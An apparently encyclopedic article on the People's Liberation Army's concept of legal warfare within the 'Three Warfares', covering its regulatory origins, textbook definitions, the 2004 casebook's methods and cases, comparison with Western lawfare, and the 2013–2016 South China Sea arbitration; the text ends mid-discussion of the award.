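# Legal warfare in the People's Liberation Army's "Three Warfares" concept

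## What the People's Liberation Army means by legal warfare

Legal warfare (*falü zhan*) is a Chinese military term for using domestic and international law to support military operations by justifying China's side, branding an opponent's conduct unlawful and weakening support for that opponent. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, groups it with public-opinion warfare and psychological warfare as the "Three Warfares". In December 2003 the Chinese Communist Party and its Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, made all three a task of the army's political work. Foreign analysts have since applied the term to a wide range of Chinese conduct, including actions in the South China Sea dispute and pressure on Taiwan. Applying it is difficult largely because the military doctrine is hard to distinguish from the legal arguments that every government makes.

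### Political work in a party army

The PLA answers to the Party, and its political officers are there to keep it under Party control. In *China's 'Three Warfares' in Perspective*, Peter Mattis (2018) writes that the PLA's purpose is to create political power for the Party, unlike a national army, which defends a state and its people. Mao Zedong made the same argument at the Gutian conference in December 1929, against comrades who thought the Red Army's only task was to fight.

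The Party holds the army to that purpose through a system called political work. It created the system along with the army in 1927 and modeled it on Lenin's Red Army, according to *淺談共軍「政工條例」之研析*, a Taiwanese officer's study of the army's political work regulations (Xiao 蕭, 2008). Political commissars in regiments and larger units, and political instructors in battalions and companies, run the Party's organizations in the ranks and look after indoctrination, personnel and morale.

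Political work is also aimed at the enemy. The PLA calls this "disintegrating enemy forces", which means getting the other side's soldiers to desert, surrender or change sides. In *充分发挥政治工作的作战功能*, a February 2004 article in the army's newspaper *PLA Daily*, Gong Fangbin (公方彬) cites the 17,000 Nationalist troops who came over at Ningdu in 1931 and the more than two million who surrendered, accepted reorganization or laid down their arms in the later civil war. These are the army's own totals and don't show how much the fighting contributed, but they explain why a political officer might count persuasion as a kind of combat.

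The Party's Central Committee and the Central Military Commission issued revised Political Work Regulations on 5 December 2003. The regulations appear in a defence ministry list reproduced in China Daily's *Laws and Policies* (2009). Such regulations go back to 1930, and the Party has revised them many times. The new part in 2003 was a few words in Article 14, on the content of political work in wartime.

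Chen Jinping (陳津萍), a colonel who taught at Taiwan's National Defense University, sets out the passage in *習近平軍改前後「三戰」組織架構轉變研析* (2018). It lists mostly routine duties, such as mobilizing troops before battle, replacing cadres, keeping discipline and handling the affairs of the dead. The list also includes conducting public-opinion, psychological and legal warfare and working to disintegrate enemy forces. Military justice and legal services follow as further duties. The analyst Elsa Kania counts those services as part of the Three Warfares in the Global Taiwan Institute's *The Implications of the Three Warfares for Taiwan (Part 1)* (2016), but the wording fits better if they are a separate task, in which case a military lawyer who helps a soldier with a family dispute would not be waging legal warfare.

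Mattis quotes another clause, which directs the political department to "give full play to the combat function of political work" by organizing the three warfares. He notes that the section to which the Party added these terms had stayed much the same since at least 1963. None of the clauses that these writers quote defines the terms.

PLA writers explain the timing by pointing to foreign wars. In the Gulf War of 1991, Kosovo in 1999 and above all Iraq in 2003, they saw the United States combine firepower with diplomacy, broadcasting and legal argument, and they concluded that the PLA had fallen behind. There was also an internal motive. Chen thinks the Three Warfares helped the political-work system justify its own survival, and Mattis likewise describes a modernizing army that was cutting hours of political education and looking for ways to make commissars useful in war. In an article that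 fits this account, Gong complains that leaders had come to value peacetime work over wartime work, and work on their own troops over work on the enemy.

### From the 2005 guidelines to the 2021 revision

In 2005 the Central Military Commission ratified guidelines (*gangyao*, literally "outline") for each of the three warfares, and the PLA's four general departments issued them jointly. The guidelines brought the concepts into officer education, training and what the PLA calls preparation for military struggle. Their existence is well attested, but the PLA has not published them, so their content is poorly documented. Outsiders know of them through a 2014 textbook of China's National Defense University, which Kania cites in China Brief's *The PLA’s Latest Strategic Thinking on the Three Warfares* (2016). Implementation was uneven. One account cited in Kania's article for the Global Taiwan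 Institute describes the army's psychological-warfare units as still at an "exploratory" stage in 2010.

The next revision of the regulations began in March 2008 and came out in August 2010. Chen explains in an earlier study, *2010年共軍修頒「政工條例」之研究* (陳, 2011), that he had to work from newspaper summaries at the time; by 2018 he could cite the text by article and item. The revision left the wartime instruction on the three warfares unchanged and added defence against infiltration and the theft of secrets alongside it. It also made the General Political Department, then the head office of political work, responsible for leading the three warfares across the army, drafting the rules for them, working with the other general departments to organize training and the study of tactics, and carrying them out under a single operational plan.

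Chen (2011) goes further and interprets the revision as extending the Three Warfares to missions short of war, such as peacekeeping and disaster relief. That would matter a good deal for peacetime cases. But the interpretation is based on an official summary that only lists the added topics, without explaining how they relate to one another.

Outsiders know less about the 2021 revision. Xinhua, the state news agency, announced it on 18 February in a notice of a few sentences, *Revised regulation on military political work released* (2021), which did not include the text. Four months later, two Taiwanese officers, Chen and Zhuang (陳 and 莊, 2021), analysed the revision in *解讀共軍2021年修頒「政工條例」之戰略涵義*. The full text was still unreleased, but they reported that the new regulations had ten chapters and 74 articles, and that official commentary stressed Xi Jinping's authority over the army and readiness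 for war. The commentary contained almost nothing about the Three Warfares.

Chen and Zhuang nevertheless conclude that the regulations still cover them, because the army bodies responsible had by then worked in their new form for more than four years. This inference is reasonable, but the most recent wording on legal warfare quoted in these studies dates from 2010.

### The three warfares defined

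Definitions of legal warfare have to come from PLA textbooks. Kania's China Brief article compares three of them and warns that they are theoretical works from influential institutions, not official statements of doctrine. Later writers often omit this warning. Her clearest definitions come from the 2015 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, which the National Defense University uses to teach senior officers.

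In that book, public-opinion warfare means using the media to weaken an adversary's will to fight and to keep one's own soldiers and civilians united. Psychological warfare targets the enemy's resolve, combat power and decision-making, and tries to split the enemy into factions. Legal warfare uses domestic law, international law and the laws of war to delegitimize the opponent and to gain legal superiority (*fali youshi*), which means being seen as the side with the better legal case.

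The same textbook gives four principles for legal warfare. Officers should take the national interest as the highest standard, respect the basic principles of the law, build the effort around military operations, and know the rules well enough to use them flexibly. The first two are in some tension, because putting the national interest first lets law shape China's arguments without determining its goals. The textbook still plainly favors respectable arguments, since a claim that foreign lawyers dismiss out of hand wins no legal superiority.

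*Winning Without Fighting*, Dean Cheng's (2012) paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, quotes a blunter definition from a 2006 interview in the Chinese newspaper *Legal Daily*. The definition has three parts: arguing that one's own side obeys the law, accusing the other side of breaking it, and finding arguments for one's own side where it has also broken the law. The PLA's 2004 casebook gives specific methods for pursuing such aims.

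PLA writers insist that the three warfares belong together. In Chen's summary of the usual formula, legal warfare supplies the grounds for the other two, public-opinion warfare provides the platform, and both take effect in people's minds through psychological warfare.

The American campaign against Iraq, as Chinese analysts understood it, is an example. Before and during the 2003 invasion, the United States warned Iraqi generals, often directly, that they would be prosecuted if they obeyed an order to use weapons of mass destruction. The threat was based on the law of war crimes, and delivering it to individual commanders was psychological warfare because it gave each of them a private reason to disobey. In the Chinese analyses that Cheng describes, Iraq had the better legal case, but a decade of publicity against Saddam Hussein had left it without open supporters. The analysts concluded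 that legal warfare does not decide wars by itself and needs military power behind it.

PLA writers want legal warfare to begin before the fighting and continue after it. Beforehand, it can weaken a hostile coalition and prepare opinion at home. Afterwards, it can help secure what the army has won, for instance through new borders, the treatment of prisoners or war-crimes charges. They consider preparing the legal battlefield as important as preparing the physical one, and this includes training legal scholars whose opinions will count abroad.

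### Who handles it

Until 2016 the General Political Department was in charge of all three warfares. Under the 2010 regulations, its propaganda department handled public-opinion warfare and its liaison department handled psychological warfare. The offices that ran the army's courts, prosecutors and judicial administration handled legal warfare, but they mainly tried soldiers, enforced the law inside the army and defended the legal interests of the forces and their members.

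In January 2016 Xi Jinping replaced the general departments with fifteen smaller bodies directly under the Central Military Commission. The General Political Department became the Political Work Department, with narrower powers, and the military courts and prosecutors came under a separate Political and Legal Affairs Commission of equal rank. Chen infers that legal warfare moved with them, because the 2010 text had tied it to the judicial offices. He acknowledges that the evidence is weak. PLA secrecy rules cover political work, no new regulations had appeared when he wrote, and he labels his own chart a forecast. Chen and Zhuang repeat the conclusion in 2021, still without a document to confirm it.

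The two studies differ on which organization is responsible for psychological warfare. In 2018 Chen placed it in the Strategic Support Force, a new service for space, cyber and electronic operations. By 2021 he and Zhuang thought that the Political Work Department's liaison bureau directed it and the Strategic Support Force carried it out. Much of this discussion concerns Base 311 in Fuzhou, across the strait from Taiwan, whose full name is the Public Opinion Warfare, Psychological Warfare and Legal Warfare Base. The studies describe propaganda, psychological operations and some cyber work there but, despite the base's name, no legal staff. The evidence that the base was transferred to the Strategic Support Force is thin in places. Kania's article for the Global Taiwan Institute relied on personnel moves, including one researcher whose published affiliation had changed from the base to the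 new force.

In April 2024, China dissolved the Strategic Support Force and replaced it with an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and an Information Support Force, so the psychological-warfare part of both Taiwanese charts is out of date. The Political and Legal Affairs Commission was not part of that change and remains the PLA body most likely to be responsible for legal warfare.

### Lawfare, diplomacy and Mattis's objection

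The nearest Western term is "lawfare", which Charles Dunlap, an American military lawyer, popularised with a 2001 essay on the use of law to reach a military objective. He was then worried about opponents who cynically exploit humanitarian rules to undermine public support for a war. By 2008 he preferred a neutral definition: "the strategy of using—or misusing—law as a substitute for traditional military means". Anyone can practise lawfare in this sense, including states, insurgent groups and activists, whereas legal warfare is a task that the PLA has given itself.

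Cheng sees two further differences. American discussion has been mainly defensive, concerned with how accusations of war crimes might constrain American commanders, while PLA writers describe legal warfare as a way to attack and seize the initiative. PLA writers also show little sign of regarding legal warfare as a misuse of law. Cheng traces this to a long Chinese tradition of rule *by* law, in which rulers used law to control the population but were not bound by it themselves.

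The textual evidence for an offensive approach is good. The cultural explanation is harder to test, and it fits poorly with Cheng's own material, in which PLA analysts cite the United States as a leading practitioner of legal warfare. Cheng was also defending a policy position in the paper, that Washington should stay out of the law of the sea convention.

The line between legal warfare and ordinary diplomacy is less clear. Foreign ministries routinely argue that their own government obeys the law and another does not. According to Cheng, a legal dispute outside a military context is not legal warfare, because PLA authors tie the concept to a military campaign under unified command. But he also says that legal warfare starts before hostilities, and he counts a 1992 statute on China's territorial sea, passed eleven years before the PLA adopted the term, as possible preparation. If preparation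 can start that early, almost any Chinese legal position related to a possible conflict would qualify, and the concept would no longer distinguish legal warfare from ordinary diplomacy.

Mattis objects that Western analysts have turned "Three Warfares" into a label for all Chinese influence work, when it is only the PLA's way of sorting its own tasks. Other bodies do most of that work. The United Front Work Department cultivates allies outside the Party, the Ministry of State Security uses academic fronts, and the propaganda apparatus buys up Chinese-language media overseas.

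Several commonly cited examples of PLA legal warfare were not the military's doing. The military did not take the lead in founding Sansha, the city through which China administers its claims in the South China Sea, in 2012. The PLA intercepted the American survey ship *Bowditch*, but the Propaganda Department and the Foreign Ministry presented the interception as domestic law enforcement. The label is easily extended beyond the military. Kania's China Brief article, for example, uses the Three Warfares to explain China's reaction to the South China Sea arbitration, and its main evidence includes an ambassador's remarks and state media reports.

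The doctrine remains relevant despite this objection. The Party directs both the diplomats and the soldiers, so we would expect similar conduct from both. General Xu Caihou, then a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, also urged the PLA to draw on civilian talent and facilities for the three warfares, which would make the army's involvement harder to detect. A case may therefore resemble the doctrine without the PLA directing it. Comparing what Chinese officials did with what the textbooks recommend is enough to show resemblance, but showing that the PLA directed the conduct requires further evidence, such as an order, a plan, a PLA author or an army unit that took part.

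### The law of the sea and the law on force

The maritime cases depend on the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which China ratified in 1996. In the territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles from the coast, the coastal state is sovereign, though foreign ships keep a right of innocent passage. In the exclusive economic zone, up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, it has rights over fish, oil, gas and other resources, while other states keep freedom of navigation and overflight. China holds that foreign navies need the coastal state's approval to operate in this zone. The United States, which has never ratified the convention, rejects this. An island can generate both zones. A rock that cannot sustain human habitation or an economic life of its own gets a territorial sea but no economic zone, and a reef submerged at high tide normally gets neither. UNCLOS has no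 rules for deciding who owns an island. States that join accept compulsory dispute settlement, so one party can take another to a court or arbitral tribunal without asking for its consent again. The tribunal decides whether it has jurisdiction, the case can proceed if the other side stays away, and the ruling binds both. Article 298 lets a state opt out for some subjects, including sea boundaries, historic title and military activities, and China did so in 2006.

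The United Nations Charter is the starting point for the law on armed force. Article 2(4) requires states to refrain in their international relations from the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. The phrase "international relations" helps explain why Beijing insists that Taiwan is an internal affair. The Charter has two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force, though China and the other four permanent members can each veto such a decision. Article 51 also preserves the right of self-defense, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state that relies on Article 51 must report to the Council immediately, and customary law requires its response to be necessary and proportionate. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held, in Nicaragua's case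 against the United States, that only the gravest uses of force amount to an armed attack. Under that ruling, a state can suffer unlawful force without having the right to respond with force, but the United States does not accept the distinction. Governments also disagree over whether a state may strike first when an attack is imminent. Far fewer accept preventive force, meaning force against a danger that may arise later, so a state would struggle to justify bombing a nuclear site or disabling a rival's AI program on that basis.

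## The army's 2004 casebook: the methods it teaches

The PLA's publishing house issued *Legal Warfare: 100 Cases*, a training text for officers, soon after the army adopted the term "legal warfare". The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, released a 619-page English translation in May 2026 in the series "In Their Own Words".

References differ on when the book was published. Some give January 2005, while The Washington Times (2026), which reported on the translation, gives 2004. Two Taiwanese officers cite the Chinese edition. Lin Shiyu (林士毓, 2007), a military prosecutor, in *從中共軍事法學原理研析法律戰發展軌跡*, and Jin Jiaming (金嘉銘, 2008), in *論中共對臺法律戰中輿論戰之運用*, both say the PLA Press published it in November 2004 and name Cong Wensheng (叢文勝) as the lead author or editor. Cheng lists what is clearly the same book under "Zong Wenshen". November 2004 looks right, which would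 place the book eleven months after the new regulations and before the 2005 guidelines.

Commentators have quoted only a little of the casebook. Cheng relies on pages 5, 8 and 184 to 186 of the Chinese edition, and Jin on page 5. White (2021), in *Reordering the Law for a China World Order*, quotes it second-hand from Orde Kittrie's book *Lawfare*. These passages and those in the newspaper establish the casebook's purpose and several of its cases, but they don't give a full list of methods, so the rest has to come from other PLA writing of the same years.

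### Law as an aid to fighting

According to Jin's summary, Cong and his colleagues define legal warfare on page 5 as using law, combined with publicity and psychological pressure, to subdue the enemy. They say officers should use the law flexibly to gain advantages and avoid harm.

In the passages of the book that The Washington Times quotes, the writers concede that law cannot "attack the opponent and directly kill the enemy", and they warn against "pinning hope on court judgments to win". They judge success by military results, so a state could lose a case in court and still count its legal campaign as a success if its forces ended up better placed.

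Officers are also supposed to use the law selectively, applying the rules that favor China and drawing attention to the obligations that burden the other side, including those that the enemy's own courts can enforce. White quotes a line that describes "a lot of room for manipulation" in the content, timing and extent of the law of war. The phrase sounds incriminating in English, but that impression depends heavily on the translation of one word, "manipulation."

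### The methods

Justifying one's own acts usually comes first. In an August 2004 article that Lin summarizes, the PLA writer Wang Xia (王霞) tells planners to go through the operations their side may carry out, find a legal basis for them and publicize it in advance. The article appeared in the journal of the Xi'an Political Academy, the military school that, according to Lin, developed the PLA's basic rules for legal warfare. Chinese analysts saw an example in the 1999 Kosovo war. The United States had no authorization from the United Nations, Cheng reports, so it argued that the bombing was consistent with the law because NATO was conducting it. The lesson is apparently to look for the next best legal authority when a government cannot get the best one.

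The second method is to charge the enemy with breaches, which a 2006 study volume from China's National Defense University calls a legal strike. Wang advises concentrating on rules that nearly every state accepts. The abuse of Iraqi prisoners by American soldiers at Abu Ghraib shows why, since people could recognize the breach from the photographs that came out in 2004 without any legal explanation. That June, *PLA Daily* ran an article treating the scandal as a lesson in legal warfare. Jin thinks the photographs destroyed what legitimacy the invasion still had.

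The evidence that the PLA teaches officers to excuse their own side's breaches of the law of war is mixed. The clearest statement of this method is in a 2006 newspaper interview that Cheng quotes, which isn't an army document. Wang comes close to saying the same. In Lin's summary, officers should keep to the basic principles of the law of war without following it rigidly, and may use its rules flexibly if international courts and world opinion do not condemn them afterwards. The second of these limits concerns what an army can get away with rather than what the law allows. PLA writers use the American bombing of a Baghdad bunker in 1991, discussed below, as an example.

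Legal deterrence (*falü weishe*) means warning opponents that they are being watched for violations and may have to answer for them. The American warnings to Iraqi generals in 2003 are the model. Wang wanted to act while the enemy's unlawful operation was still only a plan. Cheng expects the PLA to try something similar on American and allied commanders, for instance to discourage attacks on infrastructure or transport, but he cites no Chinese plan for it.

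Sanctions (*zhicai*) work through third parties. When the UN Security Council imposed an embargo on Iraq in 1990, every country trading with Iraq had to stop, even if it disliked the measure. According to Cheng, Chinese analysts admired this. Sanctions are hard to use because a government needs either the Council's agreement or an economy large enough for its own restrictions to hurt.

Yu Zhengshan (俞正山), another contributor to the Xi'an journal whom Lin summarizes, gives each phase of a war its own legal task:

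- Before the fighting, each side tries to prove that its own use of force is lawful and the other's is not, as Washington and Baghdad did in the months before March 2003.
- During the fighting, the aim is to use law to widen the space in which one's own forces can operate and to narrow the enemy's. The declaration of a wider territorial sea in 1958 fits here.
- Afterwards, law should make the results permanent. The casebook's suggestions, as The Washington Times describes them, include using courts to stabilize occupied territory and win over its population.

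### Kinmen, 1958

Kinmen, also known as Quemoy, is a group of islands a few miles off the Chinese port of Xiamen. The Nationalist government on Taiwan held it in 1958, and still does. On 23 August the PLA began shelling the islands heavily, partly to cut off the garrison. The US Seventh Fleet was already protecting Taiwan, and Washington prepared to escort supply ships to Kinmen.

On 4 September, during the bombardment, Beijing declared a territorial sea of 12 nautical miles, which foreign warships would need its permission to enter. The declaration covered Taiwan and the offshore islands as well as the mainland. In it, Beijing also accused the United States of occupying Taiwan by force.

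The United States recognized a territorial sea of only three miles, so in its view an escort could sail on the high seas almost all the way to Kinmen. Under China's new 12-mile limit, the whole approach lay in Chinese waters, so in Beijing's view an American warship protecting a convoy was intruding in a domestic conflict. China's claim was legally arguable, because a United Nations conference earlier that year had failed to agree on how wide a territorial sea could be, and China was not the only state that wanted 12 miles.

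The Washington Times reports that the casebook treats Beijing's 12-mile claim as a key use of legal warfare. Its immediate results make it a weak example. The Americans rejected the claim, and their ships kept escorting convoys inside the 12-mile line, turning back about three miles from Kinmen. Mao had ordered his gunners not to fire on the American ships. Supplies got through and the garrison held out. But Beijing gained an accusation that it repeated for more than a decade, in a numbered series of "serious warnings" about American ships and aircraft.

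Cong and his colleagues labelled the declaration legal warfare 46 years after it was made, but it may not have been. It did have a military motive. Dutton's *China and Law of the Sea* cites the Chinese historian Tao Wenzhao for the view that the Seventh Fleet's involvement in what Beijing considered a domestic matter influenced the decision. But wide coastal rights were also a lasting Chinese policy. Chiu's *China and the Question of Territorial Sea* describes how Beijing later enthusiastically supported Latin American claims to 200 miles. A government might have declared 12 miles in 1958 without a battle, and UNCLOS eventually made that distance the maximum for everyone.

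### The two wars against Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The Security Council imposed sanctions within days, and in November it authorized states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not withdrawn by 15 January 1991. China abstained on the November vote, though it could have vetoed the resolution. Cheng, citing the casebook, reports that Chinese analysts saw the sequence as a model because the United States got its legal basis before going to war.

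Chinese writers were just as interested in how Washington defended its conduct once the Gulf War had begun. On 13 February 1991, American aircraft bombed the al-Firdos bunker in Baghdad and killed several hundred civilians. The United States said the bunker was a military command post, while Chinese writings describe it as an air-raid shelter. American aircraft also attacked Iraqi troops who were retreating from Kuwait. The United States responded that soldiers who retreat without surrendering remain lawful targets. The Chinese writers saw both cases as using law to justify what a country's forces had already done.

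Elsewhere in the same paper, Cheng draws nearly the opposite lesson from the bunker strike. It led to a suspension of air attacks, and he counts this among the occasions when fear of legal sanction and lost public support restrained Western forces. The two accounts are compatible, since a government can defend a strike in public and then avoid repeating it. But a Chinese officer who learned only the first account would misjudge how much the law restrains American commanders.

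The second war presented a harder problem, because this time the side with the better legal case lost. In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1441, with China's vote. It found Iraq in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations and gave it a final chance to comply, but did not expressly authorize war. The United States and Britain argued that Iraq's breaches revived the 1990 authorization. They also sought a further resolution, but abandoned it in March 2003 for lack of support. Iraq accused the United States of planning a war of aggression in violation of the UN Charter. According to Jin, PLA writers saw this as a contest over who could claim to be acting lawfully.

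According to Cheng, Chinese analysts thought Iraq won that contest because its officials' skilful legal and diplomatic maneuvering kept the United States from getting UN approval. This view gives the Iraqis too much credit. France, Russia and Germany opposed the war for their own reasons, and France and Russia could each have vetoed a resolution whatever Iraq said.

They also thought the advantage had not helped Iraq, because it was isolated. Jin adds that Washington assembled more than forty supporting states. Their names made the war look less like an American decision, though Washington didn't need most of them for the fighting.

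The PLA's verdict that Iraq gained nothing is slightly too strong, because the lack of a second UN resolution helped to close a northern front. That is a military effect of the sort the casebook recommends. On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament failed to approve a plan for American troops to invade Iraq from Turkey. Turkey's constitution ties that kind of permission to international legitimacy, and the Turkish president had said that the deployment required a second resolution. The vote had other causes too, including public opposition to the war. The loss of the northern front made the invasion harder but did not prevent it, and Saddam Hussein's government fell within weeks, so the verdict holds for the outcome that mattered most to Baghdad.

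### Use and misuse

In 2012, Cheng contrasted American concern about the misuse of law with the PLA's unconcern. He had good evidence for the American concern. The Pentagon's 2005 National Defense Strategy had listed "judicial processes" with terrorism among the country's vulnerabilities, and the 2008 edition complained of extremists hiding behind international norms. But by 2012 Dunlap was already calling lawfare neutral. White, a Marine Corps lawyer, accepts that neutral definition but still writes of China "manipulating" international law.

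American practice has since moved closer to what the PLA describes. Cheng wrote that the United States mostly left offensive legal warfare to its diplomats. Today the legal office of US PACOM, the American military command for the Pacific, lists "counter-lawfare" among its tasks. The April issue of the U.S. Seventh Fleet's *C7F Legal Vigilance Report* (2026) faults China for declaring a "prohibited entry" area in the Yellow Sea, arguing that a state may only issue warnings in international waters in peacetime. In the June issue, the fleet defends its own boarding of stateless tankers in the Indian Ocean, citing a right of visit in UNCLOS, a convention that the United States has not ratified. The two issues could serve as examples of the first two methods in the PLA's repertoire, accusing the other side and justifying one's own, even though their arguments may well be correct.

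The comparison also needs correcting on the Chinese side, because PLA writers do have an idea of misusing law, which they apply to their opponents. Cheng himself cites the 2006 study volume on "legal counterattacks", which expose an enemy's attempts to slant or misrepresent international law. White quotes a Chinese commentator who accused Washington of seeking international rules on cyberwarfare to put a "cloak of legality" on pre-emptive strikes. Not all PLA definitions treat law purely as a tool. Yu's definition, as Lin gives it, includes using law as a weapon, but also conducting military operations in accordance with law and realizing the law's humanitarian value.

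A state can use law as a weapon without misusing it. White gives an example from 1864, when Prussia seized a Danish ship in Chinese waters. Chinese officials consulted a new translation of an American treatise on international law and correctly argued that the capture violated China's rights as a neutral. Prussia released the ship and paid $1,500.

So the difference Cheng found is probably smaller than he thought, and less cultural. Both militaries call their own legal arguments sound and the other's manipulative. The PLA does stand apart in its official doctrine, which White thinks no other state has matched.

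### How current is a text from 2004?

The Washington Times reported the casebook largely in the present and future tenses, as a description of what the PLA plans to do. A book from 2004 is limited evidence of that. As a training casebook, it also has less authority than *The Science of Military Strategy*, which a guide to PLA sources in War on the Rocks treats as the benchmark on strategy. Even so, the China Aerospace Studies Institute's introduction to *The Science of Military Strategy* warns that such textbooks are "not a bible" of Chinese strategic thinking.

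The four principles in the 2015 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* all have close counterparts in the writing of 2004, which is the best evidence of continuity. Putting the national interest first corresponds to the casebook's advice to choose the law that favors China, and respect for basic legal principles matches Wang's first limit on flexible conduct. The focus on military operations repeats the casebook's view that legal victory is not the goal. Flexible use of the rules is a milder version of the 2004 phrase "room for manipulation".

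The core ideas, then, lasted at least eleven years, through a period in which the PLA changed a great deal.

Later texts changed other parts of the thinking. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from a different institution, introduced "discursive power" (*huayuquan*), the ability to control the narrative, and made the three warfares a means of winning it in political and diplomatic struggles as well as in war. A 2014 National Defense University textbook called for the "integration of peace and warfare" and extended the three warfares to counterterrorism, peacekeeping, escort missions and border control. Kania describes both in China Brief. The casebook already covered the period before a war, but it was still written with a war in mind, so an analyst who treats it as the guide to a long peacetime dispute is applying it beyond its intended use.

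The PLA has also become much stronger since 2004. White, following Mattis, attributes legal warfare partly to China's assessment that the PLA could not win a conventional war against the United States. If so, a stronger PLA might depend on legal warfare less, or might use it differently, to justify operations it could not have attempted in 2004. The Jamestown Foundation's recent *PRC Uses Legal Warfare to Support Maritime Blockade Against Taiwan* suggests the second. International law sets no clear limit on how far a blockade may extend, and the paper argues that Beijing could use this uncertainty to widen one by stages. This reasoning would be familiar to anyone who had studied the casebook, but it comes from a Western analyst, and China has built most of the navy needed to act on it since 2004.

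China's recent conduct gives some support to the older text. When the Philippines deposited a chart of its claims around Scarborough Shoal with the United Nations in July 2026, China responded with military drills, state propaganda and legal measures, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, August 7, 2026* (2026). Cong and his colleagues taught readers to combine the three, but a government with a navy, a press office and a foreign ministry might do so without their guidance.

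## The South China Sea arbitration

The Philippines based the chart it deposited in July 2026 partly on an arbitral award it had won against China ten years earlier. Many scholars treat that dispute as one of the clearest examples of Chinese legal warfare, even though the Philippines brought the case.

### The case Manila built

The case grew out of a standoff at Scarborough Shoal, a reef west of Luzon that both China and the Philippines claim. On 10 April 2012 a Philippine naval vessel tried to detain Chinese fishermen there, and Chinese government ships came to the fishermen's aid. In late April Manila proposed that a third party settle the dispute, but Beijing wanted to discuss it only with Manila. From May, Chinese government ships repeatedly stopped Filipinos from fishing at the shoal. The Philippines began compulsory arbitration under UNCLOS on 22 January 2013, and China sent the papers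 back four weeks later.

The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, which served as the registry, published the award as *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016). Five arbitrators decided the case. China named none of them, so Shunji Yanai, a Japanese judge who was then president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, made the remaining appointments. The Philippines' lead lawyer, Paul Reichler, had represented Nicaragua in its case against the United States in the 1980s.

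Manila's lawyers had to avoid the questions of island ownership, which UNCLOS does not cover, and sea boundaries, which China's 2006 declaration had excluded from compulsory arbitration. They drafted fifteen claims that, in their view, did not depend on either question.

The first two claims concerned the U-shaped nine-dash line, which has appeared on Chinese maps since the 1940s and takes in most of the South China Sea. Manila asked the tribunal to declare that China had no rights inside the line beyond those that UNCLOS allows. The next five concerned Scarborough Shoal and the Spratly Islands, islets and reefs in the south of the sea. Manila wanted a ruling that nothing China claimed there could generate a 200-mile economic zone. Most of the rest concerned China's conduct: interference with Philippine fishing and oil exploration, damage to coral, the building of artificial islands, and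 steps that made the dispute worse during the case.

### China's position paper

On 7 December 2014, eight days before its written defence was due, the Chinese government published its *Position Paper of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (2014). It insisted that publishing the paper did not count as taking part in the arbitration. The arbitrators nevertheless treated the paper, along with letters from the Chinese ambassador in the Netherlands, as a formal objection to their jurisdiction. They held a hearing on the objection in July 2015 and issued a decision on it that October.

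Beijing mainly argued that the case was really about sovereignty. Rights at sea come from ownership of land, a principle that the International Court of Justice sums up as "the land dominates the sea". China reasoned that nobody could say how much sea it may claim from the Spratlys until somebody decided who owns them. It accused the Philippines of having "cunningly packaged" a territorial quarrel as a question of treaty interpretation. It also objected that Manila had picked out a few reefs and left out the largest island, which Taiwan holds, even though China claims the whole group as a single unit called the Nansha Islands.

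The arbitrators replied that two states can have several disputes at once, and that a dispute over ownership does not make the others about ownership too. Whether people can live on a rock does not depend on who owns it. Even if China owned every feature it claims, one could still ask how much sea comes with them.

This works for nearly all of Manila's claims but is weakest on Mischief Reef, which China has occupied since 1995 and which was naturally submerged at high tide. China argued that whether a state can acquire such a reef is itself a question of sovereignty, which UNCLOS does not address. In 2016 the tribunal declared that no state can, and so rejected China's claim to the reef as territory, though it left the ownership of islands open.

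China also argued that the two governments had already agreed to settle their disputes only through negotiation. It cited a 1995 joint statement about "eventually negotiating a settlement", several later statements, and the 2002 Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea, in which China and the Southeast Asian states undertook to resolve disputes through friendly consultations. Under UNCLOS, such an agreement can block arbitration if it excludes further procedures. None of these texts expressly excludes them, so China relied on a 2000 award about bluefin tuna, in which arbitrators had held that the absence of an express exclusion was "not decisive".

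The tribunal found that the 2002 declaration was a political document, was not intended to be legally binding, and did not rule out other means of settling disputes. It reached the same conclusion on the joint statements. It added that a state need not keep negotiating once it concludes that talks cannot succeed. China's paper had made this easier to accept, because Beijing insisted that the exchanges since 1995 had been about managing incidents and were never negotiations on the questions in the case. If so, the Philippines could fairly object to waiting longer.

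China invoked its 2006 declaration as a fallback. A court draws a sea boundary by working out what zones each coast and island generates and then dividing the overlap. China said Manila was asking for the main steps of that process one by one. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the likely result "a de facto maritime delimitation" in its *Summary of the Position Paper* (2014).

The arbitrators answered that states need a boundary only where their zones overlap, and that whether a state has a zone is a separate question. This answer was provisional, because if any island that China claimed near Mischief Reef generated an economic zone, that zone would overlap with the Philippine one, and the tribunal would have no power to divide them. In October 2015, the arbitrators accepted jurisdiction over seven claims, postponed deciding on jurisdiction over seven others, several of them for this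 reason, and asked the Philippines to clarify the last.

Finally, China argued that every state may choose how to settle its disputes, so Manila was abusing the procedure and Beijing was entitled to stay away. States do have that freedom, but both countries had used it when they ratified UNCLOS, which provides for compulsory settlement. The tribunal held that starting a case unilaterally cannot in itself be an abuse. China's absence was also not unusual. The arbitrators cited earlier cases in which Iceland, France, Turkey and Russia had refused to appear, and the United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case after losing on jurisdiction.

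### The award of July 2016

The 2006 declaration also excluded disputes over "historic bays or titles", so the tribunal had to determine what China was claiming inside the nine-dash line. It defined historic title as sovereignty over an area, and historic rights as a broader category that includes lesser claims, such as a right to fish. Chinese has separate terms for the two, and Chinese officials had nearly always used the one for historic rights. A 2011 note in English mentioned "historic titles", which the tribunal attributed to a translation error or imprecise drafting. The deciding evidence was China's conduct, since it did not treat the waters as its territorial sea and had repeatedly promised freedom of navigation and overflight there. The tribunal concluded that China was claiming something less than title, so the exclusion did not apply.

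This step is easier to criticize than most of the award, because the tribunal was deciding what an absent party had meant. But China had sent the United Nations a map of the line in May 2009 without an explanation, and could have provided one at any time afterwards. By leaving the line vague, China left the arbitrators free to decide what it meant.

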